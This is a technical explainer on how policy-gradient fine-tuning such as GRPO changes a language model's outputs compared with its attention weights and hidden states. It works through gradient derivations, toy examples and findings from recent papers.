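# How Policy-Gradient Fine-Tuning Changes a Model's Text, Attention and Hidden States

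## What a policy-gradient update computes, and how to tell a change in text from a change in the model

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways in which developers adapt a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this later phase of training into three kinds: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates given example responses; preference fine-tuning, in which the score stands in for human preferences; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answer, as it can for many mathematics problems. Preference fine-tuning and training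 on verifiable rewards both commonly use policy gradients, a family of updates that raise or lower the log-probability of sampled text in proportion to the reward it earned. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions. Here that is the language model, and the actions are pieces of text.)

Policy-gradient fine-tuning changes what a model writes, as intended. It is less obvious how much it changes the computation between input and output, which researchers inspect when trying to explain a model's behaviour.

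### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, start from the fact that the probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

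$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for all its weights, and $y_{<t}$ means the response tokens before position $t$.

The standard architecture is the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector (512 numbers in the original base model). A stack of layers then revises the vectors; Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the usual depth at 12 to 96 layers or more. The vector that a layer passes on for a token is that token's hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the work of one layer as two additions:

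$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. Attention is the only part that carries information from one token to another.

Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. A head has its own learned matrices, and multiplying a token's hidden state by them produces three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To work out how much token $i$ takes from an earlier token $j$, the head computes the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length $d_k$. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, then gives the attention weights:

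$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

If the scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sum stops at $i$ because a model that generates from left to right has no access to later tokens. The head sums the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, and adds it to token $i$'s hidden state.

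An attention weight is therefore a share of what one head reads. It is an imperfect sign of what the model is using, though researchers often treat it that way. Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a tiny vector may contribute very little.

Queries and keys are computed from hidden states, which are computed from the text, so an attention weight can change because the model's learned matrices changed or because the words did. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and a version ending in "wide". "It" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. A left-to-right model computes identical attention weights at "it" in both, since the sentences are the same up to that point. The hidden states differ at "tired" and "wide", so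 the queries differ, and the heads can weight "chicken" and "road" differently even though the learned matrices are the same.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities (or by some variant of that rule), appends it and runs the model again, repeating until the response ends. Because the draws are random, one prompt can yield many different responses.

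### The update

Each whole response then receives a single number $R(y)$, called a scalar reward. The reward may come from a reward model, which is a separate network trained to predict which responses people prefer, or from a program that compares the final answer with the known correct one. A reward that depends only on the finished response is called an outcome reward.

Training aims to raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(y)]$, over responses that the model itself samples. Calculus does not apply directly, because a random draw of tokens has no derivative and the answer-checking program usually has none either. The way round this, which Lambert derives step by step, is to write the average as a sum over all possible responses and differentiate their probabilities instead:

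$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second step uses only the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. It makes the right-hand side an average over the model's own responses again, so we can estimate it from a modest number of samples. The derivation treats each text's reward as a constant, which is correct when the score depends on the text alone. A reward computed from the model's own attention adds another term, which the next section derives.

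Practical methods replace the raw reward with the advantage $A(y)$, the response's reward compared with a baseline. The contribution of one sampled response is then:

$$A(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each gradient in the sum is the direction in weight space that most quickly makes that token more likely. The advantage is a single number whose size scales the step and whose sign determines whether the step makes the token more or less likely. In the core of Lambert's code, one line adds up the token log-probabilities, a second multiplies them by the advantages and averages, and a third computes the gradient.

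With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the update would raise the probability of correct responses and ignore wrong ones. Subtracting an average reward gives wrong responses a negative weight, so the update lowers their probability. Lambert notes that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the response being scored, and that it can make the estimate much less noisy.

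Older methods trained a second large network to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper alternative called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Take a group of four responses to a mathematics problem, with the reward that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses: 1 if the answer matches the known one, 0 otherwise. Suppose one response is correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same number, including the tokens of a muddled step in a solution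 that happened to end well. With two correct out of four, the advantages are +1 and −1. With four or none, every reward equals the mean and the reward gives the update nothing to work with. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

People disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Doing so gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, so the advantages in the example become 0.75 and −0.25. Lambert sees a drawback in leaving it out, because the model may learn the most from a hard problem that only one sample solves.

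Full GRPO also has a clipping rule, which matters when one batch of responses is used for several updates. The rule compares a token's current probability with its probability when the response was sampled. Once the ratio of the two passes a set limit in the favoured direction, the token stops contributing to the update. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and made only one update per batch, so the ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect. The reward part of its update was the plain formula above, averaged over the tokens of each response.

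The original form of GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over draws from the first distribution, of the log of the first probability divided by the second. *DeepSeekMath* used a multiple of 0.04 and estimated the divergence at each sampled token as $r - \log r - 1$, where $r$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. If the trained model gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, then $r = 0.5$ and the estimate is 0.19. If the two agree, the estimate is zero. The penalty compares only next-token probabilities, not attention weights or hidden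 states.

Many recent training runs omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems using tools, drops it to leave more room for exploration, and Lambert reports that a lot of code for training reasoning models turns it off. A measurement from a run with the penalty may therefore not hold for a run without it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is closely related to policy-gradient training. *DeepSeekMath* writes both methods as a coefficient multiplied by the gradient of a token's log-probability. In SFT, the coefficient is 1 for every token, and the text comes from a collection of examples. In GRPO, the coefficient is essentially the advantage plus a correction from the KL penalty, and the text comes from the model. SFT can therefore push a model towards text it would almost never produce, while a policy gradient can only reweight responses the model samples.

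Consistent with this, *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several sampled answers but did not raise the chance that at least one of the samples was correct. The result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, and it does not settle what longer runs on larger models can do. The paper also used a learning rate of 0.000001 for reinforcement learning and 0.00005 for SFT, a fifty-fold difference. Any comparison of how the two methods change a model's weights has to account for such differences in step size, which are unrelated to the form of the gradient.

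### Separating the text from the weights

Average attention weights can differ before and after reinforcement learning because the two versions of a model write different responses to the same prompts. Different text produces different attention even if the model's parameters are identical. Comparing averages recorded while each version writes its own responses therefore can't show on its own whether training changed the model's attention.

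Response length alone can change how much attention a head gives the prompt on average. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens up to the current one. The hundredth token of the response gives half its attention to the prompt (100 tokens out of 200), and the three-hundredth gives a quarter (100 out of 400). If training only makes responses shorter, average attention to the prompt rises even though the head still spreads its attention evenly. This could be mistaken for the model learning to make more use of the question. Changes in topic, format or wording can have similar effects, which are harder to predict.

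The remedy is a fixed-text comparison, which runs both versions of the model on the same tokens so that any internal difference comes from the weights. The software feeds in an existing response token by token and records what the model computes at each position, a procedure usually called teacher forcing. The full design has four cells, since either version can process text that either version wrote. The numbers below, invented for illustration, give the average share of response tokens' attention that goes to the prompt.

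| | Text written by the old model | Text written by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| New weights | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The obvious procedure sees only the two cells on the diagonal, 0.40 and 0.52, and reports a rise of 0.12. The other two cells show where the rise came from:

- Keep the old weights and change the text, and the share goes from 0.40 to 0.50. The text accounts for 0.10.
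- Keep the old text and change the weights, and it goes from 0.40 to 0.41. The weights account for 0.01.
- Those two effects add up to 0.11. The remaining 0.01 is an interaction, which appears only when the new weights process the new text.

The interaction can't be attributed to the text or the weights alone, so the measured effect of the weights depends on which text is used. On the new text, that effect is 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02, twice what it is on the old text. That could happen if training adjusted attention mainly for the kind of response the new model writes. Measuring on both texts is safer. Old text alone would miss such an adjustment, and new text alone may include passages that the old model would hardly ever have written, where its behaviour may be unusual.

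Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) faced this problem in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*. They trained a model that answers questions about images, and part of the reward depended on how strongly two attention heads favoured the image regions that the model's reasoning mentioned. Such a reward can rise because the attention moves to the regions under discussion, or because the model starts discussing regions that already get attention. The average response became about a third shorter, so the text certainly changed. To isolate the change in attention, Berger and colleagues ran the versions from before and after reinforcement learning on the same 200 chains of reasoning, 100 written by each. They pooled the results from all 200, which averages the effect of the weights over both kinds of text. Pooling would give 0.015 in the invented example.

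The same design works for hidden states, or for anything else a researcher can measure while the model processes text. A difference on fixed text must come from a change in the weights, but that change may not be in the head that shows the difference. Queries and keys depend on hidden states from earlier layers, so a head's attention weights can change because an earlier layer changed, even if the head's own matrices did not. The size of a difference also doesn't show how much it matters. A shift of 0.01 in an average could be noise, or it could come from the one head that determines the answer.

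One argument is that ordinary policy-gradient training changes what a model writes a lot, but changes how it attends to or represents a given input only a little, because the reward enters the update only as a number multiplying the log-probabilities of sampled tokens. The argument combines a claim about the mathematics of the gradient with a prediction about trained models, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. Even if the prediction is right, small internal changes could still cause large changes in behaviour, and a tool built to interpret the old model might not be reliable on the new one.

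## What the gradient does and does not push on

Treating a text's reward as a constant is correct for an outcome reward. It leaves something out when the reward also depends on the model's internals, for example when part of the score is the share of a head's attention that falls on some region of the prompt. Two versions of a model can then process the same words and earn different rewards, so the reward is a function $R(x, y, \theta)$ of the prompt, the response and the weights. The average reward is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y, \theta)$. The weights appear in both factors, and the product rule gives two terms:

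$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{score-function term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R(x, y, \theta)\big]}_{\text{pathwise term}}$$

The gradient has a score-function term, which changes which texts are likely, and a pathwise term, which changes the reward that a fixed text would earn. For an outcome reward the pathwise term is exactly zero, so omitting it does not change the gradient.

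### The term that standard code leaves out

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) credits the score-function term to Williams (1992), whose sampled version is called REINFORCE. Ordinary GRPO code follows the same pattern. The reward reaches the training software as a plain number, with no record of how the model's weights influenced it, so the software cannot differentiate the reward with respect to those weights.

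A few methods do keep the pathwise term. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) trains a language model to grade other models' answers. The standard derivation assumes $\nabla_\theta r = 0$, which is false here because the reward is based on the squared distance between the correct grade and the average grade under the model's own probabilities. Suppose that after some reasoning the model puts half its probability on a grade of 2 and half on 4, and the correct grade is 5. The average is 3 and the squared error is 4. The score-function term makes this reasoning less likely than reasoning that ends nearer to 5. The pathwise term leaves the reasoning as it is and moves probability towards 5. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the correlation with the correct grades by 8.4 points over supervised fine-tuning, though that comparison does not isolate the effect of the pathwise term.

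Other methods discard the term on purpose. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) scores each response by the size of the gradient it produces, then treats the score as a constant, which "keeps the update first-order". *GRAIL* (2026) weights tokens by a gradient-based measure of their importance and applies a stop-gradient, which makes the software treat a computed quantity as a fixed number. It calls the dropped derivative a "second-order term", which is accurate because differentiating a gradient takes second derivatives. The derivative of an attention weight, by contrast, is an ordinary first derivative, and a developer who drops it is making a choice about the training objective.

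Dropping the pathwise term is sometimes harmless even when the reward depends on the model. For example, some implementations subtract $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ from the reward to keep the model near its reference copy. The pathwise term is then $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)]$, which is zero because probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. The pathwise term does not cancel in this way for attention rewards.

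If a reward includes attention and the code treats it as a constant, training makes the model more likely to produce texts on which the attention already scores well. The update does not directly raise attention on a given text.

### Two sentences and one head

Suppose a model can write only sentence A or sentence B. The probability of A is the sigmoid of a single choice logit $s$, where the sigmoid $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns any number into a probability. At present $s = 0$, so each sentence has probability 0.5. The reward is the share of one head's attention that falls on the relevant part of the prompt, which is 0.6 for sentence A and 0.3 for sentence B. Each share is itself the sigmoid of an attention logit, $u_A$ or $u_B$. The average reward is

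$$J = \sigma(s)\,\sigma(u_A) + (1 - \sigma(s))\,\sigma(u_B) = 0.45$$

The gradient on the choice logit is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.3) = 0.075$. A single sample gives the same value whether the model writes A or B. If it writes A, the advantage over the average is 0.15 and the slope of A's log-probability is 0.5, so their product is 0.075. If it writes B, the advantage is −0.15 and the slope of B's log-probability is −0.5, so the product is still 0.075 and the update still makes A more likely.

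The attention logits receive no gradient from this calculation, although their true gradients are larger than the choice logit's. The pathwise term gives $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.12$ for $u_A$ and $0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.105$ for $u_B$, but standard code discards both.

If training continues, the model ends up writing A almost every time, and its average attention to the relevant part of the prompt climbs from 0.45 towards 0.6. The average can't go higher because attention to that part is still 0.6 when the model writes A and 0.3 when it writes B. A comparison on fixed text would therefore show no change. When Berger and colleagues included attention in the reward of a real model, that model also mainly changed its text, and on fixed text the two rewarded heads did not shift towards the regions under discussion.

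The toy model leaves out something important, however. It gives the choice logit and the attention logits separate parameters. In a transformer, the choice logit comes from hidden states that attention helped to build. Suppose that just before the sentence begins, the head gives some earlier token a weight of $a = \sigma(u) = 0.5$, and that the choice logit is $s = 2a - 1$, so that attending to this token favours sentence A. The chain rule now gives $u$ a push of

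$$0.075 \times 2 \times 0.25 = 0.0375$$

This push comes only from the score-function term and is half the size of the push on the choice logit. If attending to the token had favoured sentence B instead, with $s = 1 - 2a$, the push would have been −0.0375, so a reward for attention would have lowered the attention weight. The update moves attention in whichever direction makes the higher-scoring text more likely, which may not be the direction the reward's designers intended.

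Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, write out the same chain rule for models that read images. With $a$ for the attention weights, $h$ for what the head reads through them and $z$ for the output logits,

$$\nabla_a \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial h}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z \mathcal{L}$$

Changing the reward, or how the advantage is spread over tokens, alters only $\nabla_z \mathcal{L}$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output logits. A loss on the attention weights adds a separate gradient term that does not pass through those logits.

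They also compared the two routes in training. They strengthened two methods in steps, one that adds a reward for accurate perception and one that concentrates the update on tokens that depend on the image. If the stronger signal improved perception, benchmarks where poor perception caused more of the errors should have gained more, but neither method showed this systematically. When they strengthened a loss on the attention weights instead, the disadvantage of those benchmarks shrank until it had nearly disappeared. This supports the distinction only loosely, because they measured benchmark accuracy rather than attention on fixed text. The method with the attention loss also performed about the same as plain GRPO overall, averaging 46.1 against 46.5 on the smaller of two models and 57.3 against 57.0 on the larger.

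### Three meanings of "second-order"

The claim that policy gradients change attention only at second order could mean that the effect is indirect, that it is small, or that it grows with the square of the step size. Switching between these meanings makes the argument look much stronger than it is.

A text-based reward affects attention only indirectly, through the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Supervised fine-tuning and pretraining also act through token probabilities, but with a coefficient of 1 on each log-probability instead of an advantage. Pretraining starts from random weights and builds every attention pattern in the model this way. Multiplying the log-probabilities by an advantage therefore can't, by itself, explain why reinforcement learning would leave the model's internals unchanged.

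The claim that the effect is small may well be right, but it has to be tested on trained models. The reasons would have to be features that distinguish a typical reinforcement-learning run from earlier training. These are a low learning rate, relatively few updates, text to which the model already assigns high probability, and positive and negative advantages that partly cancel, all of which vary from run to run. The claim also needs to specify what the effect is small compared with, because a shift in attention can be much smaller than the change caused by new text and still alter the answer.

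The model's internals change roughly in proportion to the step size, so the claim about the square of the step size is false for them. One update changes the model's weights $\theta$ by $\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient. An attention weight $a$ is a smooth function of $\theta$, so it changes by about $\eta\, \nabla_\theta a \cdot g$. The same is true of hidden states, logits and log-probabilities.

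The KL divergence between the old and new outputs grows with the square of the step size. *LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to control training. It multiplies a proposed update by a factor $\alpha$ and approximates the resulting divergence, averaged over next-token predictions, as $\alpha^2 q$, where $q$ depends on how unevenly the update changes the token scores.

The reason is that KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The starting point is therefore the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero. Take two tokens with probability 0.5 each and raise the logit of one of them:

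| Rise in logit | New probability | Change in probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in probability, so doubling the change quadruples the divergence. A tiny KL divergence can therefore correspond to a larger change in probability. The gradient of a KL penalty is also zero at the reference model, so the penalty doesn't affect the first update and starts to matter only after the model's output probabilities have changed.

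*LoGRA* also provides fairly direct evidence that the reward changes a model's internals. The method updates only the matrices in the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer and holds everything else fixed, including the output layer, so all of the learning takes place inside the layers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way peaked at 72.3% on a standard set of mathematics problems, against 72.5% for ordinary training. This shows that outcome rewards can teach more than the output layer. It doesn't show how far the attention patterns moved, since most of the learning could have happened in the feed-forward matrices.

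### From an output error to an attention weight

The strength of the indirect push depends on how the signal changes as it travels back from the output. The signal starts as a prediction error, which is a vector with a 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of probabilities. If the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model samples the second, the error is (0, 1, 0) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1). The update multiplies this error by the advantage. When the model samples a token it gave probability 0.99, the error in that token's entry is only 0.01, so tokens the model was already confident about contribute very little to the update.

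Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, give the next step exactly. If $W$ is the output matrix, with one row per token, and $h_t$ is the last hidden state, then at a sampling temperature of 1

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial h_t} = W^\top \big(e_{y_t} - p_t\big)$$

where $e_{y_t} - p_t$ is the error vector. Everything that earlier layers learn from this token's error arrives through this gradient. It has as many entries as the hidden state, usually a few thousand, while the error vector has one for every token in the vocabulary, often more than a hundred thousand.

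Some of the error must therefore drop out. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured how much in several families of models and found that the part that the output matrix sends to zero has 95 to 99% of the length of the full error gradient. This looks like strong support for the view that the internals barely learn, but it is weaker than it looks:

- The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up. Losing 95% of the length leaves 31%, and losing 99% leaves 14%. Godey and Artzi's own figures for the alignment between the surviving part and the original, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, agree with this.
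- The lost part describes changes to the logits that no small change in the hidden state could produce. Earlier layers could not have used it anyway.
- Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, notes that the lost part still trains the output layer, and found no reliable improvement from adding extra feedback routes.
- The measurements come from ordinary web text and the usual next-token loss. The same compression applies to supervised fine-tuning, so it can't explain a difference between the two methods.

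The surviving signal then passes down through the layers. Inside an attention head, let $u_{ij}$ be the attention logit for token $i$ reading token $j$, $v_j$ the value vector of token $j$, $o_i$ the weighted average of values that the head computes for token $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient that arrives at that average. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, derive the push on the logit:

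$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,\big\langle g_i,\; v_j - o_i \big\rangle$$

The push on token $j$ is its current attention weight multiplied by how much more useful its value is than the average the head already reads. This push is generally not zero, but the pushes for one reading token always add up to zero, since attention paid to one token has to come from others. The gradients for the queries and keys are weighted sums of these pushes, and the update reaches the matrices that produce queries and keys through these gradients.

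The factor $a_{ij}$ is a reason to expect some attention patterns to change little. If a head divides its attention between two tokens with weights $a$ and $1-a$, the push is $a(1-a)$ multiplied by the difference in usefulness between their values. The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 at $a = 0.5$, 0.09 at $a = 0.9$, and 0.0099 at $a = 0.99$, about 25 times smaller than at an even split. *Echo* (2026) proves more generally that the gradient on the query shrinks towards zero when a softmax is close to saturated, meaning that one token takes nearly all the attention. A head that gives a token almost no attention therefore gets almost no push to attend to it, even if doing so would help.

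Saturation then weakens the change a second time, because a given change in the logit moves the attention weight in proportion to the same factor $a(1-a)$. Under plain gradient descent, an attention weight at 0.99 would therefore move about 640 times less than one at 0.5, all else being equal. Most training uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. This roughly cancels the first weakening, which shrinks the gradient, and leaves a factor of about 25.

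This argument applies to the attention pattern, but not to what the head passes on. The gradient on a value vector is $\sum_i a_{ij}\, g_i$, with no factor that vanishes at saturation. If a token takes 99% of a head's attention, its value vector receives nearly the full gradient from every token that attends to it. Chen and colleagues measured this gradient in several language models on ordinary text. Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, and the gradient at that token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31, mainly because of the value vectors and, to a lesser extent, the keys. So a saturated head may keep almost the same attention pattern while the content it passes on changes, which means that stable attention maps do not imply stable hidden states.

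### Why small shifts can produce different text

Text generation compounds small differences, so the text can change a lot even if the internals do not. Give two versions of a model the same prompt and the same stream of random numbers. Suppose that, as long as their texts agree, each new token has a 1% chance of coming out differently. The chance that a 500-token response stays identical is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

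or about 0.7%. With a 0.1% chance per token it is 61%. After the first difference the two versions are reading different words, so later tokens can diverge for that reason as well, with no further help from the change in weights.

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.0002 allows up to 1% of the probability to move from some tokens to others, which is enough for a 1% chance of change per token. The main *LoGRA* experiments allowed this average divergence in a single update at the start of training. An update within this limit could, in principle, change at least one token in nearly every long response.

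Many such changes are trivial, like "so" in place of "thus", but a different first word in a sentence can commit the model to a different method of solving the problem. A large change in the text is therefore weak evidence of a large change inside the model. Small internal changes can still matter, because a shift that looks negligible at each token can compound and redirect a whole response.

### The value-gradient account

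The strongest objection to the original argument is that the indirect route is how reinforcement learning teaches a model to use its own context. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and has no second network to estimate which steps deserved credit. Classical theory suggests that such methods should do badly on long responses, yet they work well. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they work because the backward pass already carries information about which earlier states mattered.

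Let $h_{t,\ell}$ be the hidden state that layer $\ell$ computes at the position that predicts token $t$. For a response with advantage $A$, the signal that reaches this state is

$$\hat{\lambda}_{t,\ell} = A \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\partial h_{t,\ell}}$$

The part with $k = t$ concerns the token predicted at this position. The parts with $k > t$ come from later tokens, because later positions attend to this one. Suppose a model works out an intermediate result of 17 early in a solution and uses it thirty tokens later. If the solution is correct, the update makes the later "17" more likely, and part of the gradient flows back through attention to where the number first appeared, changing the hidden state there so that the number is easier to retrieve. If the solution is wrong, the gradient flowing back along this route pushes the state in the opposite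 direction. The prompt's hidden states also receive gradients this way, even though the update never scores the prompt's tokens.

(Asadulaev and colleagues write their version for the last layer's hidden states. Later positions never read those, so the parts from later tokens would be zero there. The account needs the layers below, where it works.)

The paper then compares this signal with an ideal one, the gradient of the state's value. The value of a state is the reward that the model can expect from there on, and its gradient gives the change to the state that would most increase that reward. If every step of generation were differentiable, ordinary backpropagation would give an unbiased sample of the value gradient. But sampling a token is not differentiable, so backpropagation treats the sampled tokens as fixed and misses how a different hidden state would have changed which tokens came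 next. Gradients can still reach earlier hidden states through attention, which bypasses the sampling step. The paper bounds what is missing at each step by a multiple of $\sqrt{H_t / \log |V|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution (a measure of how undecided the model is) and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, so little is missing when the model is nearly certain of the next token.

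Outcome rewards train a model's internal computation. A single reward for the finished text produces a separate gradient for each hidden state, and that gradient depends on how the model used the state at later tokens.

The full hypothesis goes further, but the evidence for it is thin. Asadulaev and colleagues tested it on 20 checkpoints from the original training of a 1-billion-parameter model, using a task in which the model copies one of four labels. A score based on their theory had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with each checkpoint's gain from 10 to 30 GRPO updates. But the answer is a single token, so the task hardly tests whether credit travels back from late tokens to early ones. The bound is also tightest on tokens the model is nearly certain of, which contribute least to the update. And the exact match between policy gradients and value gradients requires continuous actions with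 added noise, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens.

The account also describes a signal that is the derivative of the log-probability of sampled tokens. Even if the reward includes attention, the update still lacks the pathwise term, which is the derivative of the reward itself.

### How the output layer and the layers below it share the learning

Gradients could reach the internals and still leave the output layer to learn most of what matters. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, studied this through the effect that an update on one token in one context has on predictions in another. To first order, the effect depends on a table of inner products between gradients, which researchers call the neural tangent kernel. Write $\phi(c)$ for the last hidden state in context $c$, $\theta$ for the weights below the output layer and $I$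 for the identity matrix. The kernel for two contexts is then

$$\underbrace{\langle \phi(c), \phi(c') \rangle\, I}_{\text{learning in the output layer}} + \underbrace{W\, \frac{\partial \phi(c)}{\partial \theta} \left(\frac{\partial \phi(c')}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} W^\top}_{\text{learning in the layers below}}$$

When an update changes the output layer for one context, it also affects other contexts, and the effect is larger the more similar their hidden states are. Hidden states from different samples tend to be rather similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Rewarding a token in one context therefore tends to raise it in others, whether or not it belongs there. Tomihari proves that if these similarities are never negative, the output layer's part of the update always raises the sampled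 token the most. This makes the model more confident in what it already tends to write, and helps to explain why its responses become less varied. Learning which token suits which context depends mostly on the layers below.

Tomihari then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The output layer approached its final position sooner than any other group of weights. The measurement scales each group's movement so that it ends at 1, so it shows which group moved earliest but not which moved furthest. A more informative experiment trained the output layer alone for a while and then unfroze the rest. The reward barely improved in the first stage and rose substantially in the second, faster than in ordinary training. Training the output layer first did not reduce how far the hidden states moved afterwards.

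Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, seem at first to point the other way. They measured every token's log-probability before and after single GRPO updates, and nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their own advantage. The explanation is that each token's change also depends on the other tokens in the batch:

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_k A_k\, \langle g_j, g_k \rangle$$

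Here $g_j$ is the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability and $N$ is the number of tokens. To keep the computation feasible, they calculated the inner products from the output layer alone. Each inner product is then the similarity of two hidden states multiplied by the similarity of two error vectors. For two occurrences of the same token with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$, the similarity of the errors is roughly $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$, which is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0001 if both are 0.99. Strong interactions therefore occur mainly between repeated tokens that the model was unsure about. When they removed such tokens from the loss, the log-probability of a matching token ended up lower 74% of the time if only the output layer was trained and 75% if the whole model was, compared with about 50% for random tokens.

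The output layer is thus a good guide to which tokens help or hinder one another in a single update, but it may not hold what a model learns over a whole run. In Tomihari's more direct test of this, training the output layer alone achieved little. *LoGRA* trained successfully with the output layer frozen.

Cheng and colleagues' work also suggests why the net change in the model's internals might be small. Suppose one of four responses is correct, giving it an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, which add up to zero. If all four open by restating the problem in the same words, the pushes from those words cancel in every layer, leaving only the pushes from whatever distinguishes the correct response from the others. The update can therefore be small overall but concentrated on the differences that decide the reward.

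### What would refute the argument

The claim about the missing pathwise term and the claim that internal changes are small make different predictions, so an experiment could provide evidence against one without bearing on the other.

- Put attention into the reward and treat it as a constant. Average attention should rise mostly because the text changes. On fixed text, the rewarded heads should do no better than in a control run that differs only in lacking the attention reward. If they reliably shift the way the reward favours, over several runs, the indirect route is stronger and better aimed than the argument allows.
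- Restore the pathwise term, or add a loss on the attention weights. Attention on fixed text should now move towards the target by much more. If it doesn't, something other than the missing term is holding it in place, and saturation would be the obvious suspect.
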